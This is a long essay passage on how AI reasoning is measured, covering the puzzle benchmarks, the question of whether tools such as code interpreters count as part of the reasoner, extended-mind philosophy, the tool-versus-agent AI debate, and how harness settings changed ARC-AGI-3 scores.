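In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of long answers directly by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a fixed number of moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. They ran ten trials at each size from 3 to 10 disks, and the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. In another version, two copies of the model took turns, and the results were worse from four disks on. The copies often moved disks back and forth without breaking a rule or getting closer to the goal.

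Long answers were therefore not the only problem. This experiment may also have made part of the task harder, since the model had to work out what to do next from a half-finished position.

### Puzzles without a solution

Lawsen was right that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible. The boat held three people, which is enough to get at most five pairs across. Shojaee and colleagues had tested models on larger groups and scored them as failing. Their revised paper stops at five pairs. They maintain that the main result is unaffected, because most of the models already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 crossings.

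However, not all reasoning models fail this way. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with those involving a two-person boat, which can be solved for at most three pairs. It also reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-person boat.

The puzzle with 100 pairs takes almost 200 crossings, but it has a simple solution. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and they repeat this until everyone is across. Partners always travel together, so no actor is ever left with the wrong agent. The model struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, where very few plans work. The number of moves is therefore a poor guide to which of two different puzzles is harder.

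### The same puzzles with code

Lawsen also asked four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, to write a function that prints the solution for 15 disks. They did so very accurately in fewer than 5,000 tokens, although the full solution has 32,767 moves. Lawsen ran too few trials to estimate the success rate reliably. The function is also such a common example that a model could reproduce it from memory, so the test can't show whether the models understood the method.

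Khan and colleagues, who work at the drug company Pfizer, call the difference between what a model can do with and without tools an "agentic gap". Without tools, OpenAI's o4-mini failed to solve River Crossing with five pairs and a boat that holds three, and sometimes said that solvable puzzles were impossible. With Python, it solved the five-pair puzzle by writing a program that searched through the possible crossings. GPT-4o, which does not reason at length, did the same.

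A code interpreter is more useful to a model that uses it to check its plans. The two models differed on a puzzle too large for a simple search, with 20 pairs and a boat for four. GPT-4o came up with a plausible rule, carried it out in Python and submitted an invalid answer. The first plan from o4-mini was also wrong, but the model ran a simulation that exposed the error, switched to moving pairs together and found a valid solution.

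The 20-pair puzzle is probably easier than the five-pair puzzle because its boat is larger, since Gemini 2.5 Pro solved a version with 100 pairs without code. Khan and colleagues instead present the 20-pair puzzle as far more complex than the ones the model had failed without tools. The five-pair puzzle is the better comparison, and code did turn a failure into a success there. The evidence consists of three shared conversations, so it shows that code can make this difference but not how often it does.

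Song, Yue and Zhang (2025), in *Thinking Isn’t an Illusion*, ran a more systematic test on two pairs of reasoning and ordinary models. They tried each puzzle five times without tools, with a Python interpreter, and with a scratchpad. The scratchpad let a model spread its solution over up to five answers and pass notes from one to the next. The table shows how many of its five attempts DeepSeek-R1 solved:

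| | No tools | Scratchpad | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tower of Hanoi, 7 disks** | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| **Tower of Hanoi, 9 disks** | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| **Tower of Hanoi, 13 disks** | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| **Blocks World, 5 blocks** | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| **Blocks World, 11 blocks** | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| **Checker Jumping, 3 pieces per colour** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scratchpad helped a great deal with Blocks World but not with the Tower of Hanoi, so room for notes is not always enough, at least when the model decides what to write down. Python did not help with Checker Jumping, although a simple search program can find the 15 moves needed with three pieces of each colour. The models could have run such a program in their interpreter, but they did not write one that worked.

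The results for River Crossing are unreliable. Song and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 with Python solved four out of five puzzles with 7, 9, 11 and 13 pairs. They also say they kept the original boat sizes, which would make all of these puzzles impossible. Either they used larger boats or their checker accepted invalid solutions.

### The argument for banning code

*On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (Schepanowski and Ling, 2025) explains why code was banned from its test with the 8-puzzle. In this puzzle, the player slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three grid with one empty space until they are in numerical order. A model allowed to use code could write a search program that keeps track of the board and tries different sequences of moves, so the model would not need to plan or keep track of the board itself. Its success would mostly show that it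 can write code, which other benchmarks already measure.

The results of Song and colleagues support this argument for the Tower of Hanoi. With Python, all four models solved every puzzle up to 13 disks, including an ordinary model that had solved no seven-disk puzzles without it. The test therefore no longer showed any difference between the models. Python had the opposite effect in Blocks World, where DeepSeek-R1 solved every puzzle with it and DeepSeek-V3 solved only one in five. Code hides differences between models when they can all reproduce a known program, but it can reveal them when the models have to work out what to write.

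In the 8-puzzle study, four models attempted 50 puzzles without code. The hardest positions take 31 moves. GPT-5-Thinking did best but solved only 30%, even after seeing worked examples of a search method. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved at most one puzzle with any of the three types of instructions. The models often tried to move tiles that were not next to the empty space.

GPT-5-Thinking's success rate rose considerably, to 68%, when Schepanowski and Ling told it what had gone wrong, gave it the minimum number of moves remaining and allowed it up to three more attempts. On average, each solution took about 24 minutes and 75,000 tokens, and used 49 moves instead of the necessary 21.

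Another experiment was more like giving a child real disks. Before each move, the model saw the current board and a list of all legal moves, and it only had to pick one. None of the models solved any puzzles, and GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier position every time. Seeing the position is therefore not enough if the model can't plan a route to the goal.

However, the rules of this experiment were stricter than the rules a child plays by. A run ended when the model returned to an earlier position, even though the prompt included only its last move as a reminder. A person can go back to an earlier position and try something else, and will often remember having been there.

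Each of these test conditions supports a different conclusion:

| Condition | What success shows | What failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| **No code** | The model can find and carry out a solution by itself | A limit on unaided search or execution |
| **No code, complete method supplied** | The model can carry out a known method | A limit on unaided execution |
| **No code, position shown before each move** | The model can choose moves that lead to the goal | A limit on planning, since the model does not have to remember the position |
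| **Code allowed** | The system can solve the problem | The system did not write or use a suitable program |

Failing to solve the puzzle without code is not yet evidence that a model doesn't understand it, since people who understand a method also make mistakes carrying it out. A better test would use problems where a memorised solution helps little. For example, researchers could start the Tower of Hanoi from an unusual position, or ask a model to find the illegal move in a short list of moves and explain why it is illegal.

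### Puzzle tests in 2026

Marcus thinks a 2026 Tufts University study vindicates the Apple paper. As he describes it, the study had AI models that control robots solve a version of the Tower of Hanoi with blocks. With three blocks, a hybrid of a neural network and a symbolic planner succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 34% for the best purely neural model. With four blocks, a size new to the hybrid, it succeeded 78% of the time and the neural models always failed.

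This supports the case for hybrids, though Marcus acknowledges that the researchers built this one for the task. It is weaker evidence about long chains of reasoning, because the three-block puzzle takes only seven moves. Some of the failures may also have come from problems controlling the robot.

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence about newer language models in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*. They tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2, on nine kinds of problem, such as the Tower of Hanoi, River Crossing, Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. A program accepted only fully valid solutions. The models did well on small problems, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell sharply, often by more than 50%. Longer reasoning did not reliably help, and improvements on one kind of problem did not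 carry over to others.

The collapse therefore persisted in models newer than those Apple tested. Utsho and colleagues treat a sudden drop as a sign that a model relies on rules of thumb instead of a real algorithm, but in the Tower of Hanoi, a model that follows the right algorithm can also show a sudden drop. If it makes one error per 1,000 moves, its success rate would fall from 60% with nine disks to 2% with twelve, only because the solution becomes eight times as long.

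The puzzle size at which models fail can also change. Most of the models in the Apple study failed at River Crossing with three pairs, but Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with it. Stronger models have since replaced the ones Utsho and colleagues tested, so their results can't show at what sizes the best models of late 2026 would fail on these puzzles.

Results from other tasks suggest that accuracy still collapses, but on longer problems than before. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 still did much worse on the longer chains in *ExeWorldBench*. GPT-6.1 Sol got nearly all its thousand-digit sums right without tools, though adding numbers requires keeping track of much less than solving the Tower of Hanoi does.

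## When does a tool become part of the reasoner?

Several critics of the Apple paper pointed out that models can solve the Tower of Hanoi by writing code. Lawrence Chan (2025), in *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, asked more broadly why we should judge the language model alone when people use it inside a larger system. Even a chat app such as ChatGPT gives its model a code interpreter and internet search. Marcus had written that he was not interested in an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that can't do arithmetic. Chan replied that a model with a simple code interpreter can do arithmetic and solve the puzzle, so discussions of AGI should consider the whole system.

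Chan also applies the Apple paper's standard to himself. He almost certainly couldn't write out the 1,023 moves for ten disks without a mistake, and would write a script instead. When he repeated the test with nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered that the task would take too many tokens, gave the correct algorithm, and then listed incorrect moves. Chan thinks training may explain this. Developers train models to solve mathematics problems and write working code, and a model that carried out an algorithm by hand for hundreds of steps would probably do badly at both. He thinks the important ability is noticing that a program would do the job better and then writing it.

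If every tool counted as part of the reasoner, a model that copied its moves from a chess engine would count as a brilliant chess player. Researchers therefore need a way to decide which tools to count, and philosophers have long debated the same question about people.

### Otto's notebook

In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue that thinking can take place partly outside the head. One example is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape by 90 degrees in one's mind takes about a second, while turning it on the screen with a button takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to choose the button. Players often use the button to find out whether a shape fits. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that turns shapes just as fast. If the implant's work counts as thinking, they see no good reason to exclude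 the button's, because the main difference is whether the work happens inside or outside the skull.

Under their *parity principle*, anything outside the head that does a job we would call thinking if it happened inside the head is part of the thinking. OpenAI's o3 did much the same as the Tetris player when it used code to rotate images in the VRIQ puzzles, and its score on rotations of real objects more than doubled. By this principle, the higher score could be a fair measure of its spatial reasoning, and the lower one measures o3 without part of its reasoning process.

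Clark and Chalmers argue that whether a tool is part of the reasoner depends on how reliably it is available, not on its location. They are answering the objection that people carry their brains everywhere but can leave a calculator at home. They ask what would follow if people always carried a pocket calculator. This was a thought experiment in 1998, but most people with a phone now always have a calculator with them.

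Clark and Chalmers's best-known example concerns memory. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes new information in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He looks up the address and goes to the same place. Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she searched her memory.

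They give four features that make the notebook part of Otto's mind:

- Otto rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant.
- He can get at the information easily.
- He accepts what he finds there automatically.
- He consciously accepted the information at some point in the past, which is why it is in the notebook.

They are less sure that the fourth is necessary. A guidebook that someone consults once would probably not qualify, and the internet would usually fail several of the criteria. For an AI system, a document that a user pastes into a single request resembles the guidebook. A file of notes that the system writes itself and consults before every action is much more like Otto's notebook.

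### Why a connection may not be enough

Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, joke that on Clark's view a pencil can think that 2 + 2 = 4 if it is connected in the right way to a mathematician. The mistake, which they call the *coupling-constitution fallacy*, is to infer that one thing is part of another because the two interact closely. The nerves leading into a muscle make it contract, but they are not part of the muscle. Similarly, Otto may depend on his notebook without the notebook being part of his memory.

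Adams and Aizawa think that whether an object is part of the mind depends on the kind of process going on inside it. Their main requirement is that thinking involves *non-derived content*, meaning that does not come from a social convention. A stop sign means "stop" because people have agreed that it does, but a thought about a tree has its meaning without any such agreement. The words in Otto's notebook get their meaning by convention, so on this account they are outside his mind.

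Clark objected that people can reason about sets by picturing overlapping circles, and that the meaning of such diagrams is conventional. Adams and Aizawa answer that convention determines what the circles mean on paper, but a mental image of them may get its meaning another way. Clark also suggested that a single theory of storing, transforming and retrieving information might cover both notebooks and brains. Adams and Aizawa reply that DVD players also process information, but so differently from brains that the shared description explains little. They admit that psychology has no established theory of what makes a process cognitive. Clark argues in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* (2006) that their objections fail and that their account needs implausible extra claims to rule out extended minds.

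Their requirement is hard to apply to AI. A chain of thought consists of ordinary words and numbers, so it would be outside the reasoner, along with the calculator. It is also unclear whether anything inside a neural network has non-derived content. If nothing does, the network doesn't think, and there is no mind for a tool to be part of. Dror and Harnad (2008) similarly argue in *Offloading Cognition onto Cognitive Technology* that thinking is a mental state, so a device without mental states can contribute to a person's thinking and extend what the person can do, but does not think.

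Evaluators of AI systems can't wait for this dispute to end, but they can still use Adams and Aizawa's warning that relying on a tool doesn't make it part of the reasoner. If a model's score falls when it loses a tool, the model relied on that tool. But a person's score would also fall in a room without light, and the light isn't part of the person's reasoning.

### What the tool changes and what it leaves behind

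The design researcher Don Norman avoided the question of where the mind ends. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, he introduced the term *cognitive artifact* in 1991 for an artificial device that maintains, displays or operates on information. Norman distinguished two views of such a device. In the *system view*, an observer sees that the person and the artifact together perform better than the person alone. In the *personal view*, the artifact has changed the task, while the person's abilities have stayed the same.

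Someone who uses a calculator for 4,827 × 6,394 types eight digits, chooses the right operation and copies the result instead of multiplying. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins similarly described a shopping list as letting shoppers do the job with other skills, such as reading, rather than improving their memory. On this view, the code interpreter let o3 treat rotation problems as programming tasks, which it was good at, but did not make it better at imagining rotations.

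Norman's distinction between the system view and the personal view explains how two reports on the same result can both be accurate. The model and its tool together improved at spatial reasoning (the system view), even though the model itself avoided spatial reasoning (the personal view).

*Partners in Cognition* (Salomon, Perkins and Globerson, 1991) distinguishes *effects with* a technology, the improvements while someone is using it, from *effects of* a technology, the improvements that remain when they work without it. In an example from *Novel Constructivist Learning Environments and Novel Technologies*, a pianist may play more rhythmically with a metronome, or may have a better sense of rhythm after practising with one. A tool's lasting effects can also be negative. Ganor-Stern suspected that calculators had left adults out of practice at arithmetic.

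A model's weights usually stay fixed during a test, so using a tool has no lasting effect on the model once the text of the session is gone. Any lasting effect would have to come through further training. In the experiment on swapping items, a solver greatly improved accuracy on the deeper puzzles, but training a small model on perfect solutions made little difference. At least for that small model, the solver helped almost entirely while it was in use.

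In *Person-plus*, Perkins (1993) distinguishes the *person-solo*, the person without resources, from the *person-plus*, the person together with their surroundings. A test could measure either. A student who has taken careful notes on medieval history has learned something as a person-plus, even if some of it is only in the notebook. According to his "equivalent access hypothesis", it matters how easily the student can find and use the information, not where it is. He adds that notes are never exactly equivalent to memorised facts, since each has its own advantages.

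Perkins says that schools let students study with textbooks and encyclopedias but usually test them with only pencil and paper. He considers much of this restriction misguided, because people can use more tools outside school. Pencil and paper are tools too, but an exam that allowed no writing would seem absurd, so what counts as "unaided" human performance is partly a convention.

### An AI as a tool and an AI as an agent

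In debates about AI, "tool" can also describe the whole AI in relation to its user. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed in 2012 that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which compares possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the user to decide whether to take it. In the passage reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a *tool AI* and an *agent AI* both start by calculating which action would give the best result by some measure. The tool AI then summarises the calculation for a person, while the agent AI carries out the action.

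Karnofsky thought a tool AI could be extremely useful and much safer than an agent, because people could examine its reasoning before anything happened. He also expected general AI to take this form by default, since nearly all existing software could run that way. According to the summary in *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute Karnofsky was criticising, replied that tool AI was not trivial to build and was not obviously what developers would or should choose.

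Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that competition would push users towards agents, partly because agents are faster. Suppose an AI needs nine minutes to prepare a decision and a person needs one minute to approve it. The person accounts for 10% of the time. If the AI becomes 90 times faster, it needs only six seconds, and the person accounts for 91%. As the AI improves, its owner can gain more by removing the person. Gwern also points out that users usually want the result itself, such as being at their destination rather than having good directions to it.

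The other part is about intelligence. An AI that can act can choose which data to examine, how long to calculate, and when to use outside software, a long-term memory or the internet. Gwern offers a short proof that agents are at least as good as tool AIs. An agent can always limit itself to giving answers, so it can match any tool AI when actions don't help and may beat it when they do. The proof assumes the agent has had enough experience to learn when actions help, which isn't always true of real systems. In a study by Ghoshal and Al-Bustami, planning and web search did not consistently improve GPT-4o's persuasive writing.

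Commercial developments, such as the coding harnesses Claude Code and Codex, have mostly gone as Gwern expected. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, likewise attributes the trend to business, since users want AI that can act. But the same underlying model can serve in either role. AMIE listed possible diagnoses for clinicians to consider, whereas Microsoft's MAI-DxO chose which tests to order for its simulated patients.

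An *integrated agent* is a system that decides for itself when to use its tools, reads the results and continues towards a goal. Chan's argument fits this kind of system best, because using a code interpreter is one of the system's own steps. If a person chooses each program, runs it and returns the output to the model, that person is partly responsible for any success.

### Five tests for a tool

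These arguments suggest five questions about any tool. The questions can help researchers determine what a score achieved with the tool measures, but they can't settle whether a calculator is literally part of a mind.

Perkins uses the term *executive function* for the part of a system that makes choices such as when to call a tool. This function can move from a person to their surroundings, as when someone follows the printed instructions for assembling a stereo. In the multiplication example, Qwen3.5-0.8B did not always call its calculating routine when it needed to, so its score partly reflects how well it identifies when to call it. A harness that sent every product to a calculator would make up for that weakness, but the harness's designer would deserve the credit for the extra points.

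A researcher can test who checks a tool's output by making the tool return a wrong answer now and then. If a calculator gives 308,638,380 for 4,827 × 6,394, a rough estimate of 5,000 × 6,000 shows the result is about ten times too large. If only a human supervisor catches such errors, the supervisor is part of what the test measures. Clark and Chalmers might draw a different lesson, because Otto's automatic trust in his notebook is one of their reasons for counting it as part of his mind. Such trust may show how closely a person and a tool are connected without showing that the tool's results are reliable.

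**Did training include the tool?** Clark and Chalmers point out that a child's brain develops around language, writing and other aids, and learns to work with them. Perkins argues that people don't automatically make good use of any tool within reach, and calls the mistaken belief that they do the "fingertip effect". Students with word processors, for example, mostly corrected spelling and small points of style, while experienced writers also used them to restructure a text. Access alone is often not enough for models either. In *BeyondBench*, GPT-5 used its tools successfully far more often than the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B. A low score with an unfamiliar tool may therefore be a poor guide to what a model could do after practice.

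**Is the tool always available?** The answer depends on where people will use the system. A score earned with web search doesn't reliably predict how the system will perform on a hospital network that blocks the internet. Short interruptions matter less, since Otto can't use his notebook in the shower either.

A tool may help across many tasks, or it may supply the solution to one. Researchers can find out which by keeping the tool and replacing the model with a weaker one. If the score hardly changes, the tool is probably doing the part of the task that determines the score. Python removed the differences between models on the Tower of Hanoi but not in Blocks World, so the same interpreter supplied the solution to the Tower of Hanoi but left much of the work in Blocks World to the model.

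### Applying the tests to seven aids

The following table gives typical answers for a general-purpose language model. Many of these answers depend on the harness, and developers do not always disclose how they trained a model.

| | Who calls it? | Who checks it? | Part of training? | Always available? | Range of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chain of thought** | Model | Model | Yes, for reasoning models | Up to the token limit | Very wide |
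| **Calculator** | Model or harness | Often nobody | Varies | Varies | Arithmetic |
| **Code interpreter** | Model | Model, if it tests its code | Often | In many products | Wide |
| **Web search** | Model or harness | Model, by comparing pages | Often | Only online | Wide |
| **Chess engine** | Model or harness | Usually nobody | Probably not | Seldom | Chess |
| **Voting program** | Harness | The vote itself | Probably not | Only in that harness | Steps with matching answers |
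| **Second model** | Model or harness | Either model | Varies | Varies | Wide |

A chain of thought is the strongest candidate for being part of the reasoner, because the network itself writes it. A code interpreter can be nearly as strong a candidate when the model chooses to use it to test and correct its own plans, as o4-mini did with the river-crossing puzzle.

Depending on the questions, a model may use web search as a general skill or as a way to copy an answer. GPT-5's gain from web search on the AIME is weak evidence of mathematical ability, because the answers were online. Researchers can reduce the risk of mistaking copying for skill by using unpublished questions or by checking which pages the model opened.

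A chess engine is the clearest example of a tool that doesn't become part of the reasoner. If a model wins a game by copying the engine's moves, the win shows the engine's strength, because a much weaker model could copy them just as well. Explaining the moves to a beginner would also test the model. Even if the engine supplied the analysis, the model would have to choose what to explain and put it into words.

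The voting program in the million-move Tower of Hanoi experiment is harder to classify. GPT-4.1-mini did not initiate the vote and received no information about it. But the program contains no knowledge of the puzzle and chooses only among answers that the model produced, so it adds reliability more than ability. The researchers divided the task into single moves and supplied the strategy for making them. It is therefore fair to claim that the whole system can execute a million steps, but not that the model organised the work.

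A second model raises a problem for Adams and Aizawa's criterion. Its process is the same kind as the first model's, and much closer to it than a calculator's is, yet most people would count two reasoners. Clark and Chalmers would allow one partner's beliefs to be stored in the other, as in an unusually interdependent couple, but only with a high degree of trust and reliance. In practice, it seems best to describe two cooperating models as a team. Such a team can do worse than a single model, as two copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro did when they took turns at the Tower of Hanoi.

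### The same tests for a person

For a fair comparison, researchers should ask the same questions about the people. A person usually decides when to use a calculator, has learned how at school, and nearly always has one within reach, so there is a good case for including calculators when measuring how well people do their jobs. A programming language would meet these criteria for a software engineer but not for someone who has never written a program.

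The closest human counterparts to the seven aids are not exact matches:

| AI's aid | Person's counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| **Chain of thought** | Notes on paper | It also gives the model more computation |
| **Calculator** | Calculator | People can mistype |
| **Code interpreter** | Computer and programming language | Few people can program well |
| **Web search** | Web search | A model reads faster |
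| **Chess engine** | Chess engine | Little, if both copy its moves |
| **Voting program** | Repeating the calculation | People may remember their first answer |
| **Second model** | Colleague | A colleague's mistakes may be less similar |

Voting, or choosing the most common answer from several attempts, works differently for people and models. An accountant who adds up a column three times may repeat the same mistake because they remember the earlier total. A model that receives each request separately doesn't remember its earlier answers, but its weights can still lead it to the same wrong answer every time.

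Chess shows how the answers for one tool can change over time. Gwern describes the history of *advanced chess*, in which people play with the help of an engine. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the engine to check for blunders. Later, players left most of the game to the engines but added a lot by choosing among the moves different engines suggested. By around 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

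In the early games, the person consulted the engine and made the decisions, so the result was evidence of how well a grandmaster could play with help. In the later games, a player who overruled the engine usually made the team play worse. A record of "a person with an engine" therefore means little unless it includes the year and how the work was divided.

### Tools that hide a missing ability

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, take a view almost opposite to Chan's. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they divide cognition into ten broad, equally weighted abilities, based on a well-supported theory of human intelligence, and adapt human tests for AI. GPT-4 and GPT-5, which newer models have since replaced, scored 27% and 57%, with especially weak results for long-term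 memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025) warns against "capability contortions", which use a strength in one area to make up for a weakness in another. For example, a model that can't form new long-term memories can search a database of past conversations, or its harness can put a very long record into each request. *a bad definition of agi* (2025), a critical reply, quotes the paper's concern that such workarounds create "a brittle illusion of general capability". For this reason, *A Definition of AGI* tested memory with external tools turned off, and GPT-5 scored zero.

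The concern that retrieval can pass for memory is reasonable. Suppose a company assistant answers a question about last month's meeting by finding the minutes. It appears to remember the meeting, but it would know nothing about it if someone had filed the minutes under the wrong name. It may also be no better at running the next meeting. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) agrees that many models use long inputs or external retrieval to "fake persistence", and asks whether a system that can't retain anything between sessions could be generally intelligent at all. With equal weights, a system that lacks this ability entirely loses only ten points, so it could still score 90%. For the same reason, allowing an external memory in the test of this ability could have raised GPT-5's score from 57% to at most 67%.

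The critical reply reasonably asks why a chain of thought isn't also a contortion, since it too lets a model use a strength in one area to help in another. Models do badly at long multiplication without written steps, so one could say the text hides a missing ability to calculate. Hendrycks and colleagues could answer that the network produces a chain of thought itself, whereas a database is outside it. But that answer relies on the kind of boundary that Clark and Chalmers question.

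People compensate for their limits in the same way. Chan would write a script rather than make a thousand moves by hand, doctors look up doses, and a well-educated adult keeps a diary. Much of education is learning to use such aids. A definition of AGI that refers to well-educated adults but excludes the tools they use every day therefore sets an odd standard for practical competence.

The ban still makes sense for a claim about memory itself. A psychologist measuring someone's memory would take away their notes, so testing a model without a database is consistent with how people take such tests. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of definitions of AGI, distinguishes the theory of human abilities, which existed long before anyone applied it to AI, from the weights and the adaptation of the tests, which were choices made for AI. The audit calls for researchers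 to disclose these choices, and the ban on tools seems to be another one. It also finds that the definition leaves open whether a system only needs to perform well when prompted.

Researchers can measure whether a workaround is brittle. They could give a system thousands of notes, some of them outdated or badly labelled, and see how often it still finds the right one. They could also teach it a new skill over several weeks and test it on unfamiliar cases. Otto can look up the museum's address in his notebook, but he can't learn to play the piano that way, and a system that relies on a record of past conversations may be limited in the same way. A system that passed both tests would have a working substitute for at least some uses of long-term memory, even if it scored poorly with the tools turned off.

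Otto's case also shows why the two scores needn't conflict. He has a serious memory impairment, and he can find his way to the museum using his notebook. A doctor monitoring his illness would test him without the notebook, while someone deciding whether he can travel alone would want to know how he manages with it.

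## Does the harness belong to the model? The case of ARC-AGI-3

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with one harness and 99.9% with another. The weights were the same in both tests, but the harnesses differed in how much of its earlier thinking the model kept from one move to the next. Whether Astra is well below people on this benchmark or level with them therefore depends on whether that memory counts as part of the model.

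### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 puzzle games. The player, human or AI, sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player has at most seven actions: five keys, an undo button, and selecting a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols.

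In the game ls20, for example, the player carries a symbol that has to match a target. Touching certain markers rotates or recolours the symbol. The player has a limited supply of energy, and each refuelling station works only once. The player has to discover all of this by trying things out. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and the later ones combine what the player learned earlier.

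Anyone can play the 25 public games. Another 55 are semi-private, meaning ARC Prize uses them to test companies' models but does not publish them. The last 55 are fully private and are used for a competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and mostly follow different rules.

### How the score works

The score, called Relative Human Action Efficiency, compares the number of actions an agent takes with a human baseline. If the baseline for a level is h actions and the agent completes it in a actions, the agent's score for that level is

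S = (h/a)², up to a maximum of 115%

Suppose the baseline is 20 actions:

| Agent's actions | Score for the level |
|---|---|
| **16** | 115% (156% without the maximum) |
| **20** | 100% |
| **25** | 64% |
| **40** | 25% |
| **100** | 4% |

ARC Prize stops an agent once it has used five times as many actions as the human median, and a level the agent doesn't complete scores zero.

Later levels count for more. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on, so the weights in a six-level game add up to 21. An agent that matches people on the first five levels but takes twice as many actions as they do on the last and hardest level gets (15 + 6 × 0.25)/21, or 79%. If it never completes the last level, it gets 15/21, or 71%, which is only about seven points lower.

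An agent can also be slow on some levels and still get a perfect score. If it earns the maximum of 115% on the first five levels, it can take 26% more actions than the baseline on the sixth and still get 100% for the game, the most any game can contribute.

The score counts only actions in the game. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that it does not penalize an agent's internal computation. A system can therefore try thousands of sequences of moves in its own simulation before making a move in the game.

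### The people behind the baseline

The human players were members of the public at a testing centre in San Francisco. They received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. Staff asked them to finish after 20 minutes on a game and stopped them after 30. They had one attempt at each game but could restart the current level. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, they got the same brief prompt and list of actions as the AI systems. They had no external tools or advice on strategy.

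About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them solved it. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. As in METR's time horizons, people who failed don't affect the figure. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player's count, but switched to the median because one lucky choice early in a level could set a standard others had little chance of matching.

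The claim that people can solve 100% of the games therefore describes the group, not a typical person. According to ARC Prize, people completed the public games in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players solved the game r11l, but only 2 of 14 solved bp35. From the logs of these attempts, OpenAI estimated that the average tester would score 48%. An AI system that scores 50% on the public games is thus about as good as the average tester, although the scale makes it look half as good as a person.

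### What GPT-5.6 forgot

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. Every model got the same short prompt and no tools. The harness carried each reply over to the next turn, so a model could write notes for later turns.

In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examined why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly. OpenAI's models reason privately before they reply, and the official harness discarded this reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. A board has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record holds at most 42 boards, while the sixth level of one public game takes people about 50 actions.

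OpenAI ran the test again with two settings it uses in its own products. *Retained reasoning* keeps the model's private reasoning in the record. *Compaction* replaces a long record with a summary instead of deleting the oldest part. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol no longer had to work out the game afresh at every move. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

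GPT-5.6 Sol's official score of 7.8% came from the semi-private games, while its 38.3% came from the public games, which ARC Prize does not use for official scores. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3% with the official 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, so the two scores differ in both games and harness.

### The same model in two harnesses

ARC Prize tested the next OpenAI model both ways on the semi-private games. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the *standard harness* lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. The *provider adapter* preserves the model's reasoning between requests, in a form outsiders cannot read, and compacts long conversations. The results depended on how much reasoning the testers asked for:

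| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| **Maximum** | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| **Extra high** | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| **High** | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| **Medium** | 38.6% | 98.4% |

The usual comparison of 62.7% with 99.9% takes the best result from each column. At the same reasoning effort, the gap ranges from 36 to 60 points. More reasoning helped a lot with the standard harness but made almost no difference with the adapter. The adapter was also cheaper, at about $19,000 for the best run compared with $26,000, because the model needed fewer actions and less text.

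Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, notes that Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none". That setting should leave little private reasoning to preserve, so retained reasoning may not explain the whole gap. Compaction, or some other difference in how the adapter presents the history, could matter as much.

Constantin also criticises news reports, including one by her own publication, that compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol, the older model, was tested on the standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. Astra was still far better, but part of the widely reported gap came from the adapter.

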